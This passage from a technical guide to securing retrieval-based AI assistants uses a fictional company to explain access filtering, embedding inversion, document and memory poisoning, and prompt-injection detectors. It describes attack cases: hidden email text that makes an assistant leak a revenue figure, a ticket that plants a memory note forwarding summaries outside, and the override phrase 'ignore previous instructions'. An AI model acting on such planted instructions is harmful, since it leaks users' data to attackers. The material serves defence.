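A company can also build a separate index for each group of users. Zhong and colleagues tested this with a million passages from Wikipedia, 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles, such as "manager" or "HR". One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a shared index, because documents open to several roles needed several copies. One index per combination of roles took up to 408 times the storage. Their compromise, HoneyBee, groups roles that read similar documents. In the most favourable test, it answered queries six times faster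 than searching a shared index and filtering the results afterwards, with 1.4 times the storage. The gain was much smaller when the simulated permissions had no regular structure. A newer method by Han and colleagues was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee in tests where each user had one role.

The remaining option is a live check. Just before giving a chunk to the model, the application checks with the source system whether the user may open the document. The result is current, but each check takes time, and the source system may limit the number of requests or be offline. If it doesn't respond, the application has to withhold the chunk.

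| Method | Security | Freshness | Speed | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | Forbidden text stays in the store | As old as the copied permissions | Good if the index supports filtering | Finds the best permitted chunks if the index supports filtering |
| Filter after the search | Forbidden text reaches the application | As old as the copied permissions | Fast until the search has to fetch many extra chunks | Few or no results for users with narrow access |
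| Separate index per group | Strong separation if the application picks the right index | Chunks have to move when access changes | Usually the fastest | Good, but users in several groups need merged results |
| Live check | The source system decides | Current | Slowest | Can leave gaps unless another filter runs first |

Wexley could combine two of these methods. It would first filter by the copied permissions, which would produce ten chunks that Tom was allowed to read at the last refresh. It would then check the live permissions on any HR files among them, in case someone had withdrawn his access since. Tom would still miss any document he had gained access to since the refresh, because the first filter would have left it out, but that error would be an inconvenience and would not disclose anything.

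Withdrawing access takes more work if the company removes embeddings instead of changing their labels. Han and colleagues warn that removing one role's embeddings from a shared index can break the index's network of links and force a complete rebuild. If the company uses separate indexes, it only has to change the affected ones.

Whichever method a company chooses, it needs a record of each decision. *AGL-1* sets a minimum: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the decision, the sources and their versions, and a reason for allowing, denying or redacting. With this record, Wexley could find out whether Tom got the letter because of an old permission, a missing label or a search that never applied the filter.

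### When a user may read 8% of the collection

Suppose Tom may read 8% of Wexley's chunks, and the search finds the ten best matches before applying his permissions. If each result has an independent 8% chance of being one he may read, then

expected permitted results = 10 × 0.08 = 0.8

probability of none = (1 − 0.08)¹⁰ = 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

Tom keeps less than one result on average, and about 43% of his questions return nothing. The assistant then tells him it found no information or, worse, answers from the model's general knowledge.

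The search can compensate by fetching more candidates. To return ten permitted results, it needs 10 / 0.08 = 125 candidates on average, but even 125 would yield fewer than ten about 45% of the time. An HNSW search also has to consider more candidates than it returns, typically five to ten times as many. Han and colleagues multiply the number considered by an inflation factor, which is the number of embeddings in the index divided by the number the user may read, rounded up. For Tom the factor is 13, so a search that would normally consider 50 to 100 candidates needs to consider 650 to 1,300. Zhong and colleagues give 1,000 as a typical upper limit on this number in databases such as pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension.

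If a user is allowed to read half the collection, the system has to retrieve only twice as many results as it needs before filtering. Han and colleagues found that filtering results from a shared index is more efficient than using separate indexes when a user can read a large part of the data. Filtering after the search suits a company wiki with a few restricted pages much better than a collection in which each employee can open only a small part.

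Assuming that permissions are independent of the question overestimates how many results Tom keeps on the questions that matter most. If he asks about pay, nearly all of the ten closest chunks may be HR files, and he loses all of those. The wiki's public page on pay policy might rank fortieth, too low for the search to return it. An HR manager who asked the same question would keep all ten results. Zhong and colleagues leave this link between questions and permissions out of their model, so an average over random queries can hide its effect.

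Users complain about empty answers, and the quickest fixes weaken the filter. A developer at Wexley might treat unlabelled chunks as public, or put everyone in a broad "staff" group that can read most collections. The developer might also repeat the search without the filter whenever the filtered search finds nothing, and tell the model to use the results only as background. Tom's salary letter is then back in the context window, protected only by an instruction in the prompt. All these changes let the assistant answer more questions, so a test that counts only good answers will show them as improvements.

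A better measure compares the results with the best ones the user was allowed to see. Zhong and colleagues find those by searching the collection exhaustively, applying the user's permissions and taking the top results from what remains. If Tom's search finds only a small share of them, the search is too shallow, and the developer can fix it without changing the permissions. If it finds them all and the answer is still poor, Tom may not have access to the information he wants, and a manager can decide whether to give it to him.

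### Files that were open to everyone all along

Correct permission checks can still expose confidential files that people have shared too widely. Suppose a Wexley manager once saved a list of planned redundancies in a folder that all employees could open. Nobody noticed, because finding the list meant knowing the folder or guessing the file's name. Once the assistant indexes the folder, anyone who asks whose job is at risk may get the list, because the ACL gives every employee read access and the filter correctly allows it.

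Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that Copilot customers had discovered it could let them read HR documents and the chief executive's email. Copilot searches with each employee's own permissions, so the organisations had most likely already given too many people access. The paper's scheme would enforce access control lists even if they were wrong, a problem the paper mentions only as future work.

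Companies should therefore review access before they connect a source to the assistant. They can list the files that every employee can open, pick out those that mention salaries, health or passwords, and ask the owners whether such wide access was intended. Wexley could also search for "redundancy" or "disciplinary" from an account with only basic rights, which is also a simple test for leakage between users. Removing a file from the assistant's index is a useful stopgap while the owner decides, but employees can still open the file until someone corrects the ACL.

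### Recovering text from stored embeddings

Filters on search results do not protect the stored embeddings from someone who copies the database. That person can try to reconstruct the original text from the embeddings, an attack called embedding inversion. OWASP includes this risk in its entry on vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM08 in the 2025 list, LLM09 in the 2026 list). Some companies store embeddings with an outside provider and keep the text in-house, assuming that the embeddings reveal little.

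*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption was unsafe. In its method, Vec2Text, one model guesses the text from its embedding. The guess is then embedded, and a second model compares the two embeddings and rewrites the guess to bring them closer. After fifty rounds, Vec2Text had exactly recovered 40.6% of 32-token Wikipedia passages, or 92% when it also kept several candidate texts at each round. With an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery was 60.9% at about that length but only 8% for passages averaging 81 tokens.

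The rate of exact recovery understates the harm. In a test on short extracts from clinical notes, Vec2Text reproduced only 26% of the extracts word for word but recovered 89% of the patients' and staff's full names (fictitious replacements for the originals). An attacker could learn whom a disciplinary letter is about without recovering every word of it.

Early inversion attacks required training a separate inversion model for each embedding model, with up to five million pairs of texts and embeddings. Research since 2025 has removed most of these requirements. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a single method that works on all embedding models. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a small number of leaked samples. Zero2Text, a method from 2026, needs no leaked pairs, according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026). Zero2Text uses a language model to propose sentences, then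 queries the victim's embedding model to select those closest to the target embedding.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further by assuming that the attacker has only stolen embeddings and doesn't know which model produced them. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate the embeddings into those of a familiar model, and an existing inversion method then turns them into text. They tested it on 50 emails from the energy company Enron. With the best pair of embedding models, a language model judged that the output revealed some information for 80% of the emails. Revealing an email's topic could be enough to count, and the recovered text was imperfect. Translation worked almost as well with 50,000 embeddings as with a million but poorly with 10,000, so a small collection is harder to attack this way.

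The latest tests cover embedding models that companies now buy. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted Vec2Text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly from the OpenAI embeddings and 31.6% from Mistral's. For general instructions, the rates were 24.5% and 18.5%. The health-related texts, such as questions about symptoms, may have been easier to recover because their phrasing was repetitive. The attack ran for at most five rounds with one candidate text at a time, so a more persistent attacker might recover more.

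For Wexley, these results matter most for short, sensitive texts, such as a one-line sick note, because long chunks are harder to recover word for word. Many vector stores keep each chunk's text beside its embedding, so a thief can read it without inverting the embedding. Inversion adds a risk when a company keeps the text elsewhere, or deletes a document but leaves its embedding behind.

### What noise, encryption and access control achieve

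Adding random noise to embeddings gives less protection than Morris and colleagues' results suggested. They found that a small amount reduced their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value and lowered search performance by only 2%, but the attack they tested made no allowance for noise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trained a model to remove most of the noise before reconstructing the text. Their score for matching word sequences was about 154% higher than that of the earlier approach. Because noise had made the earlier attack largely ineffective, this increase does not mean that the attacker recovers all the text.

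Another proposal is to multiply all the embeddings by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each embedding to length 1.

Ordinary encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup, but it doesn't stop someone with a valid password for the running database, which has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them. Some forms of encryption allow searches without decryption, but Palanisamy and colleagues report that they scale poorly. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, are also difficult to combine with searches over large embeddings.

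Most companies will therefore depend on access control. The search service needs its own credentials, and its replies should contain chunks but not their embeddings. Wexley should allow very few accounts to export the collection, and should delete embeddings whenever it deletes the documents. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* advises treating leaked embeddings as leaked documents. If someone copied Wexley's vector store, the company should investigate it as a theft of HR files, even if the thief took only embeddings.

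### Attacks that use the victim's own permissions

Even perfect permissions do not stop an injection that runs with the victim's own rights. In an example by Bhatt and colleagues, an outsider named Bob emails Alice to propose a meeting. Hidden text in the email tells her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and suggest that day of the month. When Alice asks for a reply, the assistant finds the figure of $7 million and proposes 7 May. Alice reads the draft, notices nothing odd and sends it, which reveals the revenue to Bob. A permission check on Alice would have passed at every step because she is allowed to see the figure.

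Bhatt and colleagues propose checking the permissions of everyone involved in the exchange. The assistant could use the revenue report in a reply only if Bob could also read it, or if Alice expressly agreed. This rule doesn't depend on recognising the hidden instruction, which is a considerable advantage over a filter that looks for suspicious text. Alice's consent is meaningful only if she is told which document the draft draws on, because she can't tell from the date alone.

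The rule would be inconvenient for a company that writes to outsiders all day. Wexley's customers can't open any of its internal files, so Priya would have to consent whenever a reply drew on the wiki. She might soon start clicking "yes" without reading.

It also leaves a gap if the check covers only the people meant to see the output. In EchoLeak, the employee asked Copilot a question for her own use, and the attacker's email was one of the chunks it retrieved. The attacker was not a recipient of the answer, so checking recipients would not have revealed a problem. Wexley could close the gap by counting the author of every retrieved chunk as a participant. But then the assistant could not combine a customer's ticket with an internal wiki page, and Priya needs both to answer her question about seals.

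## Controlling what enters the index and the agent's memory

Permission checks control who may read a chunk, but they don't test whether its contents are trustworthy. Every employee at Wexley may read support tickets and wiki pages, so even a perfect permission filter would give the model the hostile ticket and the page that overstates the W40's safe working pressure. A company can deal with some of this text earlier, when software copies documents into the index or when an agent saves notes to its memory. Research on defences has mostly focused on later stages. Only four of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed begin at ingestion, compared with about two thirds of the attack papers.

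### What a planted document has to achieve

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions that a planted document must meet. The search must return it for the victim's question, and it must then change the model's answer or, in an agent, the model's actions. These conditions can conflict, because a document that only repeated the question would rank very high but give the model no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted document from two parts, one for each condition.

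In their test, the attacker chose a question, such as who is the chief executive of OpenAI, and a wrong answer, such as Tim Cook. The attacker could add texts to the collection but couldn't read it or query the model, and in the stricter version had no access to the retriever either. With five planted texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468, the application gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. The size of the collection offered little protection, because a planted text only has to outrank the few documents closest to the question.

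*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that this method works only when the search results contain more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. If so, a company with several good documents on a topic would be fairly safe from an attacker who could plant only one text. That is doubtful, because Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that a single PoisonedRAG-style text still produced the wrong answer 58% of the time on the same collection, with the older model Llama 2 7B.

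### Getting past the search

Chang and colleagues objected mainly that many studies of indirect injection put the hostile text straight into the model's context window, so they tested whether a search would return it. In each of 11 public collections, they planted one text for each of 100 questions and counted a success when that text ranked among the top five results. A plain injected command never ranked that high. After an automated procedure added a few words to the front, the text almost always succeeded on seven of the collections, and usually succeeded more than 80% of the time on the two hardest. Preparing one text cost about $0.21 with OpenAI's embedding model.

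Attacks succeeded less often when genuine documents closely matched the question, while the collection's size made no visible difference. On the MS MARCO collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. At Wexley, a question that dozens of tickets already answer would be harder to poison than one about a pump nobody has written about.

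Chang and colleagues also planted emails in a real Enron mailbox and had agents answer ten common questions about it. An agent running GPT-4o followed instructions to execute the attacker's code in only 2 to 4% of runs, but it followed instructions to send a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92 to 98%. When several agents shared the work, code execution rose to as much as 80%, possibly because the agent that ran the code received only a request from another agent, not the email itself. The phishing result is the relevant one for Wexley, whose assistant runs no code. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might refuse more often.

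*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works without knowing the user's question. The attacker plants five passages and adds an instruction to the end of every user's query, for example through a compromised plugin. The altered query retrieves the planted passages, and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer whatever the user asked. Altering the query without planting passages succeeded at most 22% of the time. The number of passages mattered most on MS MARCO, where success rose from about 30% with one planted passage to more than 90% with five.

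| | Zou and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | The question | The question, and access to the embedding model | Neither the question nor the models' internals |
| Attacker's access | Can add texts | Can add one text per question | Can add texts and alter every query |
| Collection | 2.7 million texts | 11 collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and one mailbox | Three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million documents |
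| Planted texts | 5 per question | 1 per question | 5 for one chosen answer |
| Models | 8, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 8 embedding models, 11 open language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 8 open language models, including Llama 3.3 70B |
| Success | 97% | Near-perfect retrieval on most collections; 2 to 98% for GPT-4o's actions | 89 to 100% |
| What a company may not grant | Several additions on one topic | The identity of its embedding model | A position between employee and assistant |

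Someone who can rewrite every query at Wexley has already broken into the application and may have easier ways to do harm. The PIDP results therefore apply more to plugins and proxies than to support tickets. The other two studies assume an attacker with much less access. Anyone can add text through a public form or a mailbox, and an attacker can guess that a pump company's staff will ask about leaking seals. The exact wording of the question matters little, since the agents in the Enron test often rephrased it before searching and still retrieved the planted emails in nearly every run.

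Keeping the embedding model secret helps somewhat. Texts that Chang and colleagues prepared with one small open model reached the top five results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, but texts prepared with OpenAI's model did so 74% of the time on average across the models they tested. The study covered only searches that compare embeddings, without keyword matching or a second model to rerank the results. Either addition might stop some planted texts. Many applications use reranking, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, as the mainstream approach.

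### Defences in the search itself

Some defences leave the collection unchanged and alter how the search scores documents. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) proposes two. RAGPart splits each document into N fragments, embeds them separately, and averages the embeddings of every possible combination of k fragments. It runs a search for each combination and returns the documents that appear most often. Averaging with clean fragments reduces the influence of a phrase planted in one fragment.

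With five fragments in groups of three, there are ten groups. Suppose an attacker has poisoned two fragments, and a group misleads the search only if it contains both. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n,

misleading groups = C(5, 3) − C(3, 3) − 2 × C(3, 2) = 10 − 1 − 6 = 3

The planted document loses the vote seven to three. If the attacker poisons three fragments and any two are enough to mislead a group, seven groups go wrong and the document wins. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that even when the planted document loses, protection isn't guaranteed, because a search returns several documents and the planted one doesn't have to come first.

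RAGMask works on the results of an ordinary search. It hides a few words of a document at a time and remeasures the document's similarity to the question. If hiding some words makes the similarity fall sharply, RAGMask leaves them out and ranks the document on the rest.

In tests with two collections, four kinds of attack and four retrievers, both methods made the search return malicious documents less often. RAGPart reduced attacks slightly more, while RAGMask lost fewer good results. Both did better than filtering by perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. On one collection, clean documents had a perplexity of 143 and the most fluent planted texts had 74, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would have been more likely to remove the clean documents.

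These results need some caution. Pathmanathan and colleagues limited the computing effort behind some of the attacks, which left them weak even without a defence. They also measured what the search returned, not what the model answered. RAGPart depends on the attacker poisoning few fragments, but Chang and colleagues found that their added words still worked on most embedding models when scattered through the whole text.

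RAGPart mainly makes the index larger. In the example above, the search compares each query with ten embeddings per document instead of one. RAGMask adds computation to every query. If it checks 20 candidates of 300 words each, hiding ten words at a time, it runs the embedding model 600 more times before the language model starts its answer.

Neither method can recognise a harmful document that is relevant to the query without any manipulation. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a text stating that the capital of France is Berlin, which any search should return for a question about France's capital. Wexley's false page about the W40 and the hostile ticket would also rank well without tricks, so these defences would be a poor first investment for Wexley.

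### What a person sees and what a parser extracts

White text is only one way to hide words from an employee who checks a document while still getting them into the parser, the software that extracts text from a file. Xu and colleagues list a tool, PhantomText Toolkit, that hides hostile text at this loading step.

| Hiding place | What a person sees | What the parser may extract | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
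| White, tiny or off-page text | Blank space | Ordinary words | Inspect colour, size and position before discarding them |
| Metadata, comments, image descriptions, hidden spreadsheet rows | Nothing, without opening the right panel | The full text | Index only the fields the application needs |
| Invisible characters | Normal text | Extra characters that a model may be able to read | Remove or flag them |
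| Text in an image | Words, or nothing if the contrast is very low | Words, if the software reads images | Scan the recognised text like any other |
| Text layer behind a scanned page | The scan | The layer, which can differ from the scan | Compare the two |

A more general check is to render each page as an image, run text recognition on it, and compare the result with the parser's output. Words that appear only in the parser's output are worth reviewing. Recognition errors will cause false alarms, so the check suits incoming CVs and attachments better than millions of old files.

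Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text. For instance, Persian uses one to control how letters join, so the software needs a list of characters to remove for each language. Standard Unicode normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same character to one form, doesn't remove invisible characters.

Mu and colleagues report that generative models are gradually replacing older document parsers. A generative parser works from the image of the page, so it may miss white text, but it could also misread the page or follow instructions written on it. Its output therefore needs the same checks as an older parser's.

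### Planted and deleted documents in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Visible text can do as much damage. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) acted as an employee who could save and share a file on the company's SharePoint but could not access the victim's other documents. They wrote a fake sales report that contradicted the real one. Their first attempt met the retrieval condition but failed the generation condition, because Copilot presented both reports with links and a manager would probably have noticed the conflict.

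They then added a sentence that gave the fake report priority over other documents, and Copilot left the real figures out. Another sentence made it omit the link to the source. A third, which labelled the content as confidential, made Copilot refuse to answer questions on the subject, even though the genuine report was still available.

The researchers also deleted a fake report and asked about sales again. Copilot still gave the false figures, with a link that no longer worked, because it was answering from an indexed copy. It stopped once the index was updated. The contents of confidential documents could also appear in answers after the owner had deleted them. The tests are from 2024, so they don't show how long today's Copilot retains deleted files, but any application that copies documents into an index can have this delay. A developer can shorten it by making each deletion in the source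 system trigger one in the index, instead of waiting for the next full refresh.

Deleted content can also survive indefinitely in documents based on it. If the manager pastes Copilot's answer into a quarterly plan, the false figures now appear under a trusted author's name, and deleting the fake report won't remove them. The assistant may later retrieve the plan and repeat the figures to someone else. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called BRRA that deliberately feeds biased answers back into the collection as new documents.

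### Hostile text in an agent's memory

An agent's memory is a collection that the agent itself writes. Suppose Wexley's assistant can save notes, and the hostile ticket contains an instruction to remember that summaries about seals always also go to an outside address. The assistant saves the note during Priya's session. A colleague spots the ticket the next day and deletes it. Three weeks later, Priya asks the assistant to send her manager a summary, and it copies in the attacker. By then the ticket is no longer in the index, and the note looks like one of Priya's own preferences.

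Xu and colleagues list three published attacks of this type, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, which plant records that influence an agent's later searches, plans or actions. AgentPoison's records stay dormant until a request contains a particular trigger, so routine tests may miss them. According to Tran and colleagues, AgentPoison assumes that the attacker knows the internals of both the retriever and the language model, knowledge that an outsider attacking a commercial assistant would rarely have.

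The simplest protection is to block new memories whenever the context window contains text from outside the company. Much of Priya's work involves tickets, though, so the assistant would also fail to save useful things. Wexley could instead show her each proposed note and save it only if she agrees. Fixed fields are safer than free text because a setting for language or units can't hold an email address. Each employee's memory should be separate, so that one bad note can't affect everyone, and notes should expire unless the employee renews them.

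### The ingestion procedure

A company can apply the same steps, in order, to every source it connects.

1. List everyone who can write to the source, including indirectly. Only HR staff can add files to Wexley's HR system, but doctors outside the company write the sick notes. Customers' words also reach the wiki when an employee pastes in an email.
2. Give the source a trust level based on its least trusted writer. Three levels are enough for Wexley: "controlled" for documents that a named person has approved, "internal" for pages any employee can edit, and "outside" for everything else. Individual files can have a lower level than the rest of their source, as the sick notes should.
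3. Extract the text, compare it with what a person would see, and normalise it. Keep the original file, because a better parser may later reveal something the first one missed.
4. Scan the text for instructions and hidden content. Scanners miss some attacks, so a clean result should never raise a document's trust level.
5. Record the provenance of every chunk, meaning its source, author, version, date and trust level, along with its readers.
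6. Keep outside content apart from internal content, preferably in a separate index. A question about holiday rules then never searches the tickets.
7. Link everything the application creates to the material it came from, so that removing a source also removes or flags its summaries, cached answers and memories.

Derived text needs a trust level too. A cautious rule gives it the lowest level among its inputs:

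trust(summary) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n))

If the assistant writes a summary from nine wiki pages and one ticket, the summary counts as outside text because the ticket does. Over time this rule would push much of the collection down to the lowest trust level, so employees need a way to review a document and raise its level. The index should record who raised it.

The false working pressure for the W40 shows why "internal" is not the highest level. Wexley should have the assistant take safety limits only from an approved data sheet.

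### One ticket from submission to removal

Although Wexley can't restrict who writes tickets, it can limit what they submit. A plain-text form keeps out white text and document metadata, but not invisible characters. Wexley can hold attachments in a separate store until an employee decides that the assistant needs them.

The hostile ticket might then enter the index with this record:

```
chunk:         T-20418/1
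source:        public support form
author:        unverified
received:      2026-11-30 14:12
trust:         outside
readers:       all staff
parser:        version 3.2
scan:          nothing found
derived from:  ticket T-20418
```

In this example, the scanner misses the attack because the added lines are visible and politely worded. The record can't prevent the model from following them, but it does show that a stranger wrote part of the context. Ordinary code elsewhere in the application can use that information when the model tries to send an email.

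The separate ticket index limits which questions the attacker can reach, but the application has to search that index to answer a question about seal failures. Some defences that Xu and colleagues describe look for agreement among the retrieved documents, which would be risky here because one person can file twenty tickets that agree with each other. A cap on the number of results from one sender would help a little, until the attacker used several addresses.

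Suppose a support engineer notices the ticket a week later. Wexley deletes it and looks up everything whose record lists T-20418 as a source, including the chunk, its embedding, two cached answers, a saved memory and Priya's summary for her manager. The assistant had ten chunks in its context when it wrote the summary, and nobody can tell for certain which of them affected it, so Wexley has the assistant write the summary again without the ticket. Research tools such as RAG-Forensics, which Xu and colleagues list, trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, so they help only after someone has noticed that the answer is wrong.

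Text that people copy by hand has no such link, so if Priya pasted three lines of the ticket into the wiki, the lookup would miss them. Searching the vector store with the deleted ticket's text should find close copies. Emails that have already left the company can't be recalled, but the mail log lists who received them.

Wexley should practice removing content before it has to do so for real. An employee can file a harmless ticket about an invented part number, ask the assistant for a summary, and save the summary to the wiki and to memory. After deleting the ticket through the normal process, the employee searches every store for the part number. Any result is a copy that a real removal would also have missed.

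## Detecting injected instructions

A detector is a rule or model that labels text or behaviour as a likely injection. Examples include the scanner that let through Wexley's hostile ticket and the classifier that EchoLeak's email got past. Companies can add a detector without changing the model or the rest of the application, which makes it an attractive first purchase. Its value depends on its detection rate (the share of hostile items it flags) and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless items it flags).

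### How detectors work and what they miss

Pattern rules search text for wording from known attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions". Well-made rules first undo simple disguises, such as encoded text. They run in a few milliseconds, so an application can apply them to every user message and every chunk. But they match only wording that someone has already listed, and the lines in Wexley's ticket read like an ordinary office request. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a detector that used only such rules and found a limit on how much subtle indirect injection it could catch. The limit comes from the nature of the attack, so adding more rules would not remove it.

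A trained classifier is usually a small language model fine-tuned on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each passage, and the application flags passages that score above a threshold. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard all work this way. A classifier can detect a reworded command, but its input usually leaves out the user's question, so it can't check whether the command fits what the user wanted.

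A larger, general-purpose model can judge whether the text contains an injection. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work while an attacker plants instructions in what they read. Without a defence, at least one of four standard attack wordings achieved the attacker's goal in 54.5% of cases. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, none did, and the judge wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results.

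Weaker judges did much worse. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of attacks, and still missed 16% after the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. An open model with 0.6 billion parameters flagged 63% of clean results as attacks, but when it could reason before answering, it missed 76% of attacks instead. Hostile text can also influence the judge.

PromptArmor also removes the text it finds. The judge copies the suspect words, and ordinary code deletes the matching words from the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation. The agent can then continue with the user's task. In the test with GPT-4.1 as the judge, agents under attack completed 72% of their tasks, compared with 64% without a defence. At Wexley, Priya would still get the customer's complaint about the seals. But if the judge copied only half of the hostile lines, the other half would reach the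 main model.

A known-answer test turns a model's weakness to injection into an alarm. The application tells a separate detection model to repeat a secret key, such as seven random characters, and to ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. For a detection model g, an instruction s that contains the key k, and a text x,

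x is hostile if k does not appear in g(s + x)

where s + x means the two texts joined together.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, improved the test by training the detection model to be easier to hijack. Their training alternates between attack and defence. An automated attacker searches for text that makes the main model do the attacker's task while the detection model still repeats the key. The detection model then learns to lose the key when it reads those attacks and to repeat it when it reads clean text, by minimising

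−(average loss on hostile text) + β × (average loss on clean text)

The loss is small when the output is close to the key, and β sets how much weight false alarms get.

On short language tasks such as spam detection, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of attacks. But Shi and colleagues found that it missed 49% of attacks on agents, and *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that it caught only 38.3% of attempts to extract a system prompt. Such a request may not distract the detection model from its key. The test is also weak when the attacker wants the application to do its normal task but get the wrong result, such as labeling a spam message as harmless.

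Some detectors measure signals inside the main model. Attention Tracker, a method from 2024, checks whether the model's attention moves from the developer's instruction to a command in the data. The activations that Ye and colleagues measured could provide another signal. Measuring either signal requires access to the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted model normally doesn't have. Shi and colleagues left attention tracking out of their comparison for this reason.

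The remaining kind of detector checks whether an action follows from the user's request. MELON, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Attacker Moves Second*, runs the agent once normally, then again with an instruction to summarise the tool results in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results, not the user. At Wexley, MELON would detect an attack if the agent still tried to email an outsider when its only task was to summarise a ticket. However, MELON compares only tool calls, so it would miss data that leaves through an image address in the answer, as in EchoLeak.

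| Detector | Where it sits | What it cannot see there |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | On user messages, and on chunks at ingestion or after retrieval | Commands in unfamiliar wording |
| Trained classifier | The same places | The user's request, if it reads each chunk alone |
| Judge model, with or without removal | Between retrieval and the main model | What the main model will do with the text |
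| Known-answer test | Between retrieval and the main model | Attacks that leave the detection model's own task intact |
| Internal signals | Inside the main model as it reads | Anything, if the supplier keeps the internals closed |
| Action check | Between a tool call and its execution | Data that leaves in the answer itself |

### Two detectors built for RAG

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) presents nokast-secureRAG, a detector with about half a billion parameters that sits between the search step and the main model. It checks the retrieved text together with the user's question because the same sentence can be harmless or hostile depending on the context. For example, "Delete all previous output" is normal in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news article.

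A 35-billion-parameter model wrote 5,233 pairs of questions and retrieved texts. A larger model from a different family then labelled every pair without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched for 95% of pairs. Rai trained the detector on pairs with matching labels and tested it on 659 others. A separate test used 120 matched cases, in which the same sentence appears once in a harmless context and once in a hostile one.

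| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Matched cases with both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Protect AI | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Pattern rules | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| The same small model, untrained | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |

The headline figures somewhat overstate the detector's performance. The main test left out 81 held-out records because the two labelling models gave them different labels, and those records were probably among the hardest. The training and test data also came from the same generator and share attack templates. The user's question contributed less to detection than the design suggests. Without it, the detector still caught 98.7% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 3.8%.

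Rai also tested the detector on 300 false passages from the PoisonedRAG study, and it classified 298 as safe. These passages, like the false wiki page about the W40, contain no instructions for the detector to find.

In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) added layers of detectors to a customer-support chatbot with 500 documents. The first layer applies pattern rules and a classifier to the user's message. The second scans retrieved chunks with a smaller set of patterns and labels each part of the context with its origin. The third checks the finished answer for leaked system-prompt text, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's usual manner.

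The test set contained 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions from a dataset of 5,080 samples. Averaged over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time without a defence and 11.3% with all three layers. The success rate was 38.6% with the best single layer, the check on answers, and 35.1% with NeMo Guardrails, an existing open-source system. Ahmed and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 4.8% for their framework and 8.4% for NeMo. Their framework added about 61 milliseconds to each answer.

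The false alarm rate covers users' questions, not documents, so it doesn't show how many harmless chunks the scanner would remove. It also conflicts with another result in the paper. The first layer alone wrongly stopped 5.1% of harmless questions, and later layers cannot release a question that the first has stopped, so the combined rate should be at least 5.1%. The attack results may also be optimistic, because 1,440 of the attacks were GPT-4o's paraphrases of others in the set. If versions of one attack ended up in both the training and the test data, the classifier was tested on attacks very similar to some it was trained on.

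Of the 32 attacks that got through, 12 used phrasing that the first layer didn't detect, and 8 hid a hint in a document instead of an explicit command. Neither study tested adaptive attacks, in which an attacker who knows the defence designs attacks against it and revises them until one succeeds or a budget runs out.

### Ten hostile chunks in a million

Suppose a company processes 1,000,000 chunks a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of hostile chunks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

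hostile chunks flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

harmless chunks flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

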